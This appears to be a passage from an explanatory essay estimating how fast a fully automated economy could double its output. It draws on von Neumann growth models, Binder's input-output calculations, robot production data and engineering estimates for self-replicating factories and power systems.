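On regulation, Erdil and Besiroglu cite England's attempt from the 1780s to the 1840s to protect its industrial lead by banning the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. Smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament eventually gave up. The case suggests that one country can't keep a technology to itself. It is weaker evidence that many governments could not agree to limit a technology they all feared.

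Erdil and Besiroglu judge each of six objections "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth, but they still put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. The objections also overlap. In the task model, a law that requires a human judge, an AI system that nobody trusts to work alone and a robot that cannot rewire an old house all leave people with tasks that the economy needs. How much each of these matters depends on the elasticity between tasks, so a very low elasticity would strengthen several objections at once.

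Later work has made this weakness more serious. Erdil and Besiroglu thought that an elasticity below about a third could block very large gains, but that such values were probably outside the plausible range. Jones and Tonetti now use 0.3 as their central value, partly because Gechert and colleagues arrived at that figure for capital and labour, and tasks should be even harder to substitute for one another. If people kept a quarter of all tasks, an elasticity of 0.3 would limit the total gain in output to about sevenfold. Spread over a decade, that is growth of about 22% a year, short of the 30% threshold. But output could quadruple before people became a bottleneck, and that would take two years if factories could double the number of machines every year.

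## Input-output accounts: how fast today's industries could copy themselves

Factories that double the number of machines every year need robots to run them, but also steel, electricity, buildings and machine tools. The industries that supply these have to double as well. A growth model summarises this in one number, output per unit of capital. Measuring that number requires knowing what each industry needs from every other.

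Governments publish that information in input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. As Binder explains, statisticians ask businesses what they buy and from whom, then add up the answers by industry. The tables show, for example, how much electricity and ore aluminium smelting uses, and how much aluminium aircraft manufacturing uses. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The American survey runs every five years, but the tables take so long to compile that the latest detailed set covers 2017. Companion accounts record the machines and buildings each industry owns.

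The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such a set of industries can grow. He presented the model at Princeton in 1932 and published it in German later that decade. The English translation, *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945), assumes constant returns, so that doubling every input doubles output. It also assumes that workers consume only necessities, which count as an input much as fuel does, that all other income goes into expansion, and that labour and natural resources can grow without limit. The assumption of unlimited labour was unrealistic for a human workforce, but it suits an economy that builds its workers in factories.

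### Two industries

Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines, robots do all the work for free, and nothing wears out.

| To produce one unit a year of | Steel used up each year | Machines in use |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 0.5 | 1 |
| Steel | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Let m be the yearly output of machines and s that of steel. The mills have to make enough steel for both industries:

s = 0.5m + 0.1s, so s = 0.56m

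The number of machines the two industries need is

m + 0.5s = 1.28m

If every new machine goes into expansion, the stock grows at the rate

g = m / 1.28m = 0.78 per year

Output then doubles every 10.6 months. For example, an economy with 1,150 machines would put 900 in machine factories and 250 in steel mills. The mills make 500 units of steel a year, keep 50 and send 450 to the factories, which build 900 machines a year, or 78% of the existing stock.

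No other division of the machines gives faster growth. With 575 machines in each industry, the factories could build only 575 a year, or 50% of the stock, and the mills would make more steel than the two industries could use. Real economies start with the wrong mix, and Binder's separate model of the transition suggests that correcting it would take several years.

Von Neumann also proved that the fastest growth rate equals the interest rate. If a unit of steel sells for 0.43 times the price of a machine, both industries in the example earn 78% a year on their capital. At any other price, one would earn more than the other. An interest rate that high makes it very expensive to wait for a factory to be built or to pay extra for durable equipment.

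With hundreds of industries the calculation is the same, but it needs a computer. Let x be the list of yearly outputs. A holds the inputs each industry uses up per unit of output, D the replacements for worn-out capital, and B the stock of capital. Then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

The left side is everything the economy makes, and the right side is everything it uses up, replaces and adds. The von Neumann growth rate is the largest g for which some list of outputs satisfies the equation. If 5% of the machines in the example wore out each year, the growth rate would drop from 0.78 to 0.73.

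Von Neumann divided time into steps. In QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)*, a modern textbook version, industries can use no more of a good in one period than they made in the period before. A machine enters production as an input and comes out as a slightly older machine.

### American industry without workers

Binder applied this method to 398 American industries in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). The calculation uses the 2017 tables and about $34 trillion of capital, including roads, water systems and public power stations. It sets household consumption and exports to zero and replaces every worker with robots and computers. Otherwise, each industry produces exactly as it did in 2017.

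The result depends on how many hours the machines run. "Full production" in the table means that plants work at capacity during their existing shifts. "Emergency" means round-the-clock work, as in wartime, with normal stops for maintenance. In the last column, the machines never stop. Each row includes the deductions from the rows above it.

| Growth rate (per year) | Current use | Full production | Emergency | Every hour of the week |
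|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Less the cost of robots and computers | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Less depletion | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Less construction lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Doubling time after all deductions | 1.5 years | 1.3 years | 1.2 years | 9 months |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns. Robots could service machines faster than people do, but cutting tools would still wear out and furnaces would still need to cool. These rates are maximums, reached only if owners reinvest everything. If owners reinvested half, output would double about every 20 months.

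The economy that grows this fast has a very different mix of industries from today's. Construction rises from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, and basic metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Robot manufacturing and data centres together make up less than 2% of output.

### Why a six-week payback does not mean six-week doubling

That small share is surprising, because robots look like a very good investment. A humanoid robot has much the same kinds of parts as a car, and Binder assumes that mass production would bring its cost down to $30,000. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized one for about $13,500. If a robot's work is worth $30 an hour and it works nearly all of the year's 8,760 hours, it does about $260,000 worth of work a year, so it would earn back its $30,000 cost in about six weeks.

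But $260,000 is what people would charge for the same work. The saving to an employer who buys a robot would explain a rush to build them, but not how quickly robots can make more robots. To make more, robots need lathes, steel, buildings and power, all of which take much longer to reproduce.

Suppose each machine in the two-industry economy needs a robot operator that takes a tenth as much steel and factory capacity to build as the machine does. The factories then have to produce 1.1 machines' worth of equipment for every machine they add, so the growth rate falls from 0.78 to 0.71 a year. If the robots took no steel or factory capacity to build, growth would only return to 0.78, however quickly they had paid for themselves in saved wages.

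Computers are cheaper still, if Binder's assumptions are right. They rest on an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, that 10^15 operations a second are probably enough to match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips performs about 30 times as many and costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre. Because the server can run all year and people work about 2,000 hours a year, it could replace about 130 workers.

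Carlsmith's plausible range covers four orders of magnitude, so Binder also tries a case in which both robots and computing cost ten times as much. At emergency use, growth falls by about 40%, from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, and output doubles every year and a half, though Binder later wrote that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly. Commenting as djbinder on a forum copy of the post, Binder accepted that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth strongly, but thought they would probably not stay so high for long.

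### Metals, oil and electricity

A larger economy would have to mine poorer ores and drill deeper wells, which takes more equipment per tonne. Binder estimates how much more for economies two, five and ten times the present size, assuming technology does not improve.

| Capital needed per unit extracted (now = 1) | Economy 2 times as large | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
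| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium (for strong magnets) | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Coal | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Natural gas | 1.3 | 2 | 3 to 4 |
| Oil | 2 | Not possible | Not possible |

Of the common metals, copper would constrain growth the most. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the capital stock means mining roughly as much again. Ore now contains about 0.5% copper. By the time the economy had grown tenfold, miners would be working ore with about 0.15% copper and processing more than three times as much rock for each tonne of metal. Below about 0.1%, the copper is bound in the minerals of ordinary rock rather than in separate grains, and extracting it takes at least a hundred times as much energy.

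Even so, copper hardly affects growth. If mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed twenty times as much capital, the rate at emergency use would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75, because mining these metals is a small part of the economy. Aluminium, which is abundant, can also replace copper in most wiring. An aluminium cable has to be thicker to carry the same current but weighs half as much.

Oil is a more serious constraint. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover about 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that about 500 billion went into building the capital that exists today. On that basis, an economy five times as large would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels, more than is left. With output doubling every year, oil would run short after two or three years. This estimate is rough. One reader of the post also pointed out that factories can already make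 liquid fuel from coal or gas. There is enough coal for many doublings, but burning it would be disastrous for the climate.

If everything ran on electricity instead, growth at emergency use and with projected 2030 costs would be 0.50 a year with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, compared with 0.79 with fossil fuels. At 2023 costs, the solar figure drops to 0.37. Four hours of storage would not keep a power grid running through the night, as Binder has since agreed, so a reliable solar grid would lower growth further.

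These results suggest that the depletion row in the main table understates the loss of growth. Binder calculated that row by doubling the capital that mines and wells need, and says that this also covers the switch to renewable power. The doubling lowers growth by 0.09 a year at emergency use, but switching to solar power with batteries would lower it by 0.34, even before counting construction lags. Binder's later summary therefore gives a better figure for an economy that gives up fossil fuels, a doubling time closer to two years than to one.

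### Waiting for factories

A factory under construction ties up steel and concrete that produce nothing until it opens. At an interest rate of 5%, a two-year wait adds about 10% to the cost. In an economy growing at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year, the same resources could have multiplied fivefold in that time.

Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. Materials arrive gradually, so on average they sit unused for about half the construction time. The main table assumes an average delay of six months for structures and one month for equipment, which lowers growth at emergency use from 0.70 to 0.59. This reduction may be too large, because Binder thinks robot crews could build a factory in three to six months, which would at least halve the delay for structures.

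Lags matter more the faster an economy grows. Suppose a unit of capital produces A units of new capital a year, and each new unit starts work L years after it leaves the factory. The capital that starts work today came from the smaller stock that existed L years ago. If capital grows at rate g, that stock was smaller by a factor of e^(gL), so

g = A e^(−gL)

The table solves this equation for several values of A and L and gives the doubling time in months.

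| Capital produced per unit of capital (per year) | No wait | 1 month | 3 months | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 9.0 | 10.2 | 14.7 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.9 | 9.8 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 5.2 |

Making capital eight times as productive cuts the doubling time to an eighth if there is no wait, to about a quarter with a three-month wait, and only to about a third with a one-year wait. When the wait L is long compared with the doubling time, the growth rate g is roughly ln(AL)/L, where A is the productivity of capital, so further gains in productivity add very little to growth.

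Monthly doubling would therefore be extremely hard to reach with present construction times. If equipment takes three months to build, construction of the equipment that starts work today began when the capital stock was one-eighth its present size. Capital would have to be eight times as productive as it would need to be without the delay, producing its own value every five and a half days instead of every six weeks.

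### Better methods for an automated economy

American companies in 2017 chose methods suited to an economy with expensive workers and low interest rates. They built offices and bought labour-saving machines that last for decades. In a later part of the same project, Binder estimates how fast an automated economy could grow without these methods, using only existing or past technology.

| Methods | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
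|---|---|---|
| As in 2017 | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without offices and other things that only people need | 0.88 | 9 months |
| Also with better management, shorter-lived equipment and more labour per machine | 1.28 to 1.41 | 6 to 6.5 months |
| Oldest and newest methods combined, closest comparisons only, without offices | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Oldest and newest methods combined, all comparisons, with better management and shorter-lived equipment | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 5 months |

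All five rows assume emergency use, paid-for robots and very fast construction, with no time lost to permits. None of them allows for depletion.

Binder most trusts the change that removes things only people need. An automated mine needs no payroll department, canteen or truck cabs, and an automated company doesn't need most of its offices.

Better management helps less. In a typical industry, one of the best plants produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of the gap between good and bad plants, the share that other studies attribute to management, research, computing and education.

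Shorter-lived equipment could help more. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last thirty years is a tiny fraction of the capital stock after ten, so the money spent making it last another twenty would have been better invested elsewhere. Lighter, cheaper machines that are replaced sooner make more sense, but how far engineers could take this is largely guesswork. The more optimistic figures come from estimates by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for each type of equipment, and Binder says no measurements support them.

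Companies could also assign more labour to each machine, since Binder estimates that robots and computers would do a worker's job for about 8% of the present wage. The gain is uncertain because economists have measured the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour only from much smaller changes in wages.

The older methods provide a more concrete check, because factories actually used them. Binder repeated the calculation with American tables going back to 1947 and found that the fastest possible growth rate with free labour had more than halved since then. The rate fell even though industry became far more productive, because much of that progress consisted of replacing workers with machines. A modern steel mill needs far fewer people than a 1947 mill but ties up more capital for each ton of steel, so the old mill is the better investment when labour is free.

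Binder therefore let a computer program choose the cheapest source of each product from the methods of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. A product made the 1972 way has to use 1972 construction and law firms, and only the 2017 economy can make robots and computers. Only 97 of the 398 products are similar enough across the decades to compare. The closest comparisons use physical units such as tons and kilowatt-hours, but they don't adjust for quality. Others rely on inflation-adjusted prices, which makes the highest growth rates the least certain.

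Binder's central range for the growth rate is 1 to 2 per year, a doubling every four to eight months, and he concludes that known methods cannot go much faster. Monthly doubling requires 8.3 per year, more than four times the top of the range. Depletion could lower the range considerably, given how much electrification slowed the economy with 2017 methods.

### How reliable the method is

Binder's tables record dollar values, but von Neumann's model uses physical quantities. Hamburger, Thompson and Weil (1966) had the same problem in *Computation of Expansion Rates for the Generalized von Neumann Model*, when they applied the model to American tables for 1919 to 1947, condensed to nine industries. They warned that dollar figures are in principle inadequate, but doubted that anyone would ever collect physical data for thousands of products.

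Using prices does not by itself distort the result. In the two-industry economy, suppose a machine costs $1,000 and a unit of steel costs $200. A dollar's worth of machines then takes 10 cents' worth of steel, and a dollar's worth of steel takes $2.50 worth of machines in use. The calculation still gives 0.78, as it would at any other prices.

Industries that sell many different products cause a problem. A dollar spent on "machinery" may buy part of a crane or part of a precision grinder, and an economy growing at full speed would need a different mix from the one in the accounts. Finer tables reduce this problem and also change the estimated growth rate. The American rate with free labour is 0.61 with 398 industries, and 0.54 with 45 industries and a different source for capital.

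The data are also less detailed than the figure of 398 suggests. The accounts record how much capital industries own for only about 70 broad groups, and Binder gives each industry the average for its group. Yet the growth rate depends most on how much capital each industry needs.

This bears on a dispute in the comments about computer chips. One reader thought that making the most advanced chips might be the main obstacle to doubling every year, because chipmaking is extremely complex and new equipment takes a long time to arrive. djbinder replied that chips need only a small share of the economy's capital, and that an economy could make up for long lead times by building more chip plants. The reader was not convinced that money could buy such rapid expansion, and suggested the shortage might appear only after several doublings.

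The reader has a point, because an input can take a small share of spending and still be hard to expand. If only a few companies can make an essential machine, the economy has to copy their skills and suppliers before it can copy the machine. Binder's later calculation gives chip plants extra time to start up, and growth hardly changes, but that does not settle whether the plants need much more capital than other electronics factories. djbinder admitted that the bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger industry. Automated factories could probably use older chips for many jobs, but the AI systems that run them might need newer ones.

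Results for other countries suggest that the figure of about a year also holds outside the United States. Using tables from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Binder found growth rates with free labour from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The average was 0.54, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data are unreliable. Ireland's rate of 1.14 is high because foreign companies report profits there but own little machinery in the country.

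An older calculation gives a similar result only by coincidence. Vienneau's *The Maximum Rate Of Growth Around The World* used trade data for 2001 and set wages to zero, which gave the United States a maximum growth rate of 107% a year, a doubling in slightly less than a year. The method counts only the inputs that industries use up, not the machines and buildings they need to own, and it assumes that production takes exactly one year. If production took six months, the same data would imply growth of 107% every six months.

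Assuming that production methods stay fixed can bias the results in either direction. Companies would find substitutes for scarce materials and learn from building the same factory many times, so growth could be faster than Binder calculates. But the model also assumes that the thousandth factory is as easy to supply and connect as the first, and it leaves out land. It treats the United States as a closed economy, so goods that Americans now import have to come from industries that use American methods.

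A fast-growing economy might also produce little that people want. Hamburger and colleagues described an economy where rabbits can multiply without help from any other industry. If rabbits multiply faster than everything else, the model's maximum growth rate is theirs. In Binder's economy, construction and machinery play the role of the rabbits, but they are at least useful for making other things.

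The growth rates depend most on the assumption of full automation, meaning that machines can do every job in mining, metalworking, construction and power supply. Clumsy robots would not change the rates very much. In the case with tenfold costs, which covers a $30,000 robot that works at a tenth of the expected speed, output still doubles every year and a half. A necessary job that no robot can do is a bigger problem, because it would eventually make people a bottleneck again. Growth could also be slow under full automation if owners consumed most of the output or governments limited the number of robots, so *The AI Industrial Explosion* goes too far when it argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen.

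## Engineering estimates: robots, factories and power supply

Hanson's argument begins with factories that double physical capital in a few weeks or months. Binder's accounts of American industry gave a doubling time of four to eight months, even with the best known methods. Part of the gap comes from how much the factory has to copy. Within weeks, a machine-tool plant can make as many machine tools as it contains, but other industries make its steel, building and electricity.

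### Single industries and the whole economy

Later in the same project, Binder calculated a payback time for each industry. For steel, this is the time mills take to produce all the steel in a second set of mills, including the steel in their machines and buildings. The calculation uses the 2017 tables, assumes round-the-clock operation, and leaves out offices and construction delays.

| Industry | Payback time | Growth rate if nothing else were scarce (per year) |
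|---|---|---|
| Computing | 10 days | 36 |
| Materials-handling equipment | 17 days | 22 |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 20 |
| Machine shops | 19 days | 19 |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 13 |
| Electric power | 30 days | 12 |
| Oil and gas | 41 days | 9 |
| Whole economy | 10 months | 1.15 |

All seven industries take less than the 44 days that monthly doubling allows, but the economy as a whole grows at only 1.15 per year, doubling about every seven months.

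The earlier example of an economy that makes only steel and machines shows how this can happen. A mill that produces one unit of steel a year needs half a machine. Building half a machine takes 0.25 units of steel, or 0.28 including the steel the mills use themselves, and the mill makes that much in a little over three months. But the economy doubles only every 10.6 months, because machine factories have to build the half machine, and they need a full year to reproduce their own equipment. In the real tables, this can happen without any industry being that slow, because each one needs some of the output of many others and these requirements add up.

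Hanson's figure therefore fits a single industry's own product quite well. The slow end of the range, "a few months", is fairly close to Binder's seven months for capital as a whole. Monthly doubling is at the fast end and would require an economy to grow seven times as fast as the one in the tables.

Speeding up the slowest industry would not be enough to make the economy double every month. When Binder assumed that all energy was free, the estimated growth rate rose from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, a doubling every five and a half months. Machine tools, steel and other capital goods then limited growth.

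### What a factory has to make for itself

Von Neumann, whose growth model Binder used, also studied machines that copy themselves. He imagined one that floats in a sea of spare parts, picks out the pieces it needs and joins them according to instructions on a tape. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) reports the work of a NASA summer study that took up the idea in 1980. The study shows how easily such a machine can seem to reproduce with the example of a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot.

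Robots that assemble other robots come close to the case of machines making machines. In 1980 the Japanese company FANUC announced a plant where robots would build other robots, supervised by about 100 people. According to Freitas and Zachary (1981), FANUC expected the plant's output to be worth $70 million in the first year and $300 million within five. They thought that robots made by robots would become cheaper and find more uses, creating demand for still more robots. FANUC has run a fully automated plant near Mount Fuji since 2001, according to IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025). Yet world production of industrial robot arms takes about eight years to double at its recent pace. Assembly is only one of many steps in making the arms, and production also depends on customer demand.

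The NASA study's own design was meant to carry out all the steps. A 100-ton "seed" factory would land on the Moon and grow by using lunar soil and sunlight. Five paving robots would melt the soil into slabs of basalt for a floor. Mining robots would dig a ring around the site and bring in material. One part of the factory would extract useful elements from this material, and other parts would turn them into components and electronics and assemble these into machines. The designers aimed for a replication time of one year.

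Closure is the engineers' term for a factory's ability to supply all its own needs. Suppose the lunar factory could make 96 of its 100 tons and Earth sent the other four, mostly chips and bearings. After ten doublings there would be 1,023 new factories, and Earth would have shipped about 4,100 tons. If Earth could not increase those shipments, they would limit growth, however fast the factories made everything else. *Are self replicating machines feasible* treats closure of nearly 100% in matter, energy and information as the most critical requirement, which means the factory must also make the tools that make its components.

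The NASA team argued that closure was plausible but did not prove it. A proof would have required a list of every part in the factory, down to the screws and springs, and a demonstration that the factory could make each one in the right quantity within the year. The one-year figure is therefore a design target. It is still informative because the team was trying to design a fast-growing factory and assumed it needed no workers, yet aimed for a year rather than a month.

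Forecasts of this kind have been too optimistic before. Between 1973 and 1976 the Japanese government supported a study of factories in which ten people would do the work of 750. Its goals included factories capable of "self-reproduction". Fifty years later, no factory comes close to copying itself without people and outside suppliers.

### How fast robot production has grown

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) collected production figures for five types of robot. Across the five types, output doubles about every three years on average.

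| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |

The figure for humanoid robots is the least reliable guide, because it is easy to keep doubling from a few hundred robots to a few thousand, and most buyers wanted them for research or publicity.

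Growth has continued in 2026, although published counts differ. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about 3.4 times Denain and Rivière's figure for 2025, a doubling time of about seven months. But Counterpoint's figures imply about 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year, while *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) cites the head of a Chinese industry body as putting China's shipments alone at more than 40,000 in the same period. Counterpoint attributes the growth mainly to shops, amusement parks and public transport. Most factory and warehouse robots are still on trial.

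A new factory can double its total output within weeks at a constant rate of production, because the total doubles whenever the factory has run for twice as long. Such a doubling does not by itself support Hanson's "weeks". Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* reports that the Chinese company finished its 5,000th personal robot on October 25 and its 10,000th two weeks later. Had PrimeBOT kept the same pace, the next doubling of its total would have taken four weeks and the one after that eight.

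Sudden demand can make production grow much faster than usual. Denain and Rivière looked at military goods in wartime, and the table shows their yearly growth figures as doubling times.

| Product | Doubling time before | Doubling time during |
|---|---|---|
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | Not growing | 5.4 months |
| American tanks, Second World War | 9 months | 5.6 months |
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 3.1 years | 8 months |
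| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 2.5 years | 13 months |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | Not growing | 16 months |
| Small camera-guided drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 6.6 years | 2.5 years |

Production of these goods never doubled in less than five months, even when a government could convert car factories to make them. Each increase also came at the expense of other goods. A whole economy cannot grow that way, so these cases overstate how fast one could have grown with the same workers and methods. But wartime factories had to recruit and train people, which an automated economy would not.

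For humanoids, the scarcest component at present is the precision reducer, a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid has six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones, as well as some smaller reducers. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for only 500,000 humanoids even if no other industry bought any. That is about thirty times the output of 2025, or five doublings. Tesla's plans suggest this limit could matter soon. La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* reports that Tesla has begun to produce its Optimus humanoid in California and aims to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, or about a million a year. Elon Musk has told investors to expect slow growth at first.

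Reducers need tolerances of micrometres, rather than the nanometres that computer chips need, and can be made without a clean room. Denain and Rivière think output could rise ten- to thirtyfold under strong demand. New factories take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though a company can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. If robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, humanoid production would by then have reached about 200,000 a year. Denain and Rivière consider five to ten million a year plausible by the end of 2030, which would mean production doubling every six to eight months.

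These estimates assume ordinary engineers and human factory workers. They mostly leave out robots that help to build robots, which could save a lot of labour. Denain and Rivière calculate that factories making ten million humanoids a year would need at most 120,000 workers, or one for every 83 robots made a year. A robot that could replace one of those workers would assemble a copy of itself in less than five days, though it would depend on suppliers for every part.

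A shortage of humanoid parts may not limit an automated economy as a whole, because most of its robots don't need to be humanoid. Binder expects robot arms on factory floors, self-driving excavators and cranes, and arms on mobile bases. But these machines also need motors, gears and bearings, and the excavators need a lot of steel.

### From one doubling a year to one a month

In Forethought's note on robot factories, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect industry to speed up in stages. They think AI systems would first direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then take over the physical work. If the machines were much like today's but AI did all the thinking, the robots and the industries that supply them could copy themselves about once a year.

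An economy can double every year even if some things take longer than a year to build, provided that owners plan ahead. If a new mine needs three years, they must start mines eight times as large as the present ones for the rest of the economy to keep doubling. The long wait makes mines more expensive, but an economy can afford this because mines are a small part of its capital.

Davidson and Hadshar expect later doublings to take less time because manufacturers learn by producing. In many industries, costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. If robots and their factories take fewer resources to make, they also reproduce sooner. The table shows how long the doubling time would take to fall from one year to one month if each doubling shortened the next by a fixed percentage.

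| Reduction with each doubling | Doublings needed | Time needed | Growth of the economy by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 9.2 years | 13 million-fold |
| 20% | 11 | 4.6 years | 2,300-fold |
| 30% | 7 | 3.1 years | 125-fold |

If learning were fast, monthly doubling could follow yearly doubling within a few years, but only after enormous growth. The table also overstates how quickly old industries would learn. A long-established industry may already have produced thirty times its present yearly output. Even if its production doubled every year from now on, its cumulative output would take almost four and a half years to double once. Few humanoid robots have been built, so they could become cheaper quickly, but the steel, cement and machine tools needed to make them would improve much more slowly unless AI found better methods without needing production experience.

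### Power supply

Power supply is the slowest part of an economy that gives up fossil fuels. Binder finds that with today's solar panels, power takes 1.6 years to pay for itself and the whole economy grows at 0.48 per year, which doubles it about every 17 months. Binder therefore asked how fast a power system could reproduce if engineers designed it only to reproduce quickly, allowing for decades of further development but nothing as speculative as nanotechnology.

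The energy payback time of a solar panel is the time it takes to generate the energy used to make it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and generates 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. A power system that grows on its own output cannot grow faster than 1 divided by the payback time. In this example the limit is 0.1 per day, so doubling takes at least about a week.

Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, mostly because manufacturers build them to survive 25 years outdoors. Binder's panel has to last only one year. It is a plastic film, like the sheeting farmers lay over soil, which robots would unroll and fasten down with steel staples. The film contains two light-absorbing layers, each half a micrometre thick, made of crystals called perovskites. A square metre weighs 100 grams, takes 4.1 megajoules to make and delivers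 40 watts on average at a sunny site. At that output, it takes about 28 hours to generate the energy used to make the film alone.

Most of the cost comes from delivering the electricity where and when people need it. Including copper cables, voltage converters, a 1,000-kilometre transmission line and batteries for the night raises the payback time to about ten days. The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron, and release it by letting the iron rust. They lose almost half of the energy put in, but iron ore costs almost nothing.

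The system also needs smelters, cable works and battery factories, and these take energy to build. Binder measures this with a breakeven time. An aluminium smelting cell, for instance, takes 2.6 terajoules to build, and the aluminium it makes in a year represents 62 terajoules. The energy passing through the cell matches the energy spent on the cell after about 16 days. In a slow-growing economy this hardly matters, because the cell runs for years. But if capital grows at rate g per day, the average machine has run for only 1/g days, and its construction adds a larger share to the cost of what it has made. The payback time becomes

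T = T₀ + gS

T₀ is the payback time without factories. To get S, multiply each process's contribution to T₀ by the breakeven time of its equipment, and add up the results. The fastest possible growth rate is the one at which gT = 1. For the system with a long line and batteries, T₀ is 10.4 days and S is 154, so

154g² + 10.4g = 1, which gives g = 0.054 per day

At this rate the power supply doubles every 13 days. The last column of the next table also includes the time to process materials and build the factories, which Binder estimates at two to five weeks for each plant.

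| Design | Payback time without factories | Fastest doubling with factories | Also with time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used on site, daytime only | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9 days |
| Used on site, with batteries | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km line, daytime only | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km line, with batteries | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

Several parts of this design are untested. Nobody makes such panels on a large scale, and one of the battery's catalysts has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, not a year. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, estimated the size and construction time of the 36 kinds of plant. The delivery fleet is the most optimistic item, with a breakeven time of 38 days against 732 for trucking today. Binder's most useful check replaces all the new plants with factories and suppliers as capital-intensive as present ones. The system then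 takes 32 days to double, not counting construction delays. The conclusion that power could double in weeks therefore depends more on the panels being thin and short-lived than on guesses about future factories.

Even so, the result is only an upper limit on growth, because it treats everything outside the power system as free. It rules out one obstacle to monthly doubling, and Binder claims no more than that. Binder thinks mining and smelting probably would not slow growth much. Chips, robots and vehicles might, since they need long supply chains and precise manufacturing, and nobody can calculate a minimum for them from the chemistry of their materials. The accounts of present industry suggest that the economy would take five and a half months to double even if energy were free. To reach monthly doubling, engineers would have to redesign machine tools, steelworks, vehicles and chip plants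 as drastically as Binder redesigned the solar panel.

### Small machines and living things

In Davidson and Hadshar's last stage, machines small enough to build things from individual molecules copy themselves within days or weeks. One reason to take this seriously is that smaller machines can work faster for their size. If a robot arm a metre long can assemble its own weight in parts in a day, an arm a thousandth as long, with its tip moving at the same speed, could assemble its own weight in about a minute and a half. The smaller arm has a thousandth of the distance to cover, and the parts it handles are proportionally smaller.

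Assembly is again only one step, because the small arm also needs small parts. Making a kilogram of plastic or metal takes the same chemical energy whatever the size of the machines. The best steel and aluminium plants already use only about twice the physical minimum, so more efficient chemistry could not speed up production of these materials much. Small machines would also save little on batteries and power lines. Binder concludes that even nanotechnology would need weeks to double its energy supply if it stored and transmitted power as other industries do. If it used sunlight where it fell, several days might be enough.

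The fastest algae and photosynthetic bacteria double every couple of hours in good conditions, using little more than light, water, air and dissolved minerals. They show that a machine that makes nearly all of its own parts can reproduce hundreds of times faster than monthly doubling requires. But they only make more of themselves. They cannot supply electricity, carry energy over long distances or form large rigid structures, so they could not run an economy alone.

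A reader commenting on a forum copy of Forethought's note suggests a way around this. Fruit flies can double their mass every one to three days, and metamorphosis shows that animals can turn one kind of body into another. Engineers might therefore breed huge quantities of small, fast-growing animals and merge them into large biological robots, which would then build factories. This would avoid worldwide supply chains for gears and chips. But fruit flies eat sugar and yeast that other organisms have made, much as von Neumann's machine builds copies of itself from ready-made parts. Once the stored food ran out, the flies could multiply only as fast as their food supply grew. Their growth rate is therefore poor evidence for how fast a whole economy could double, and nobody knows how to merge the animals into robots or get those robots to build factories.

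### Sunlight, land and heat

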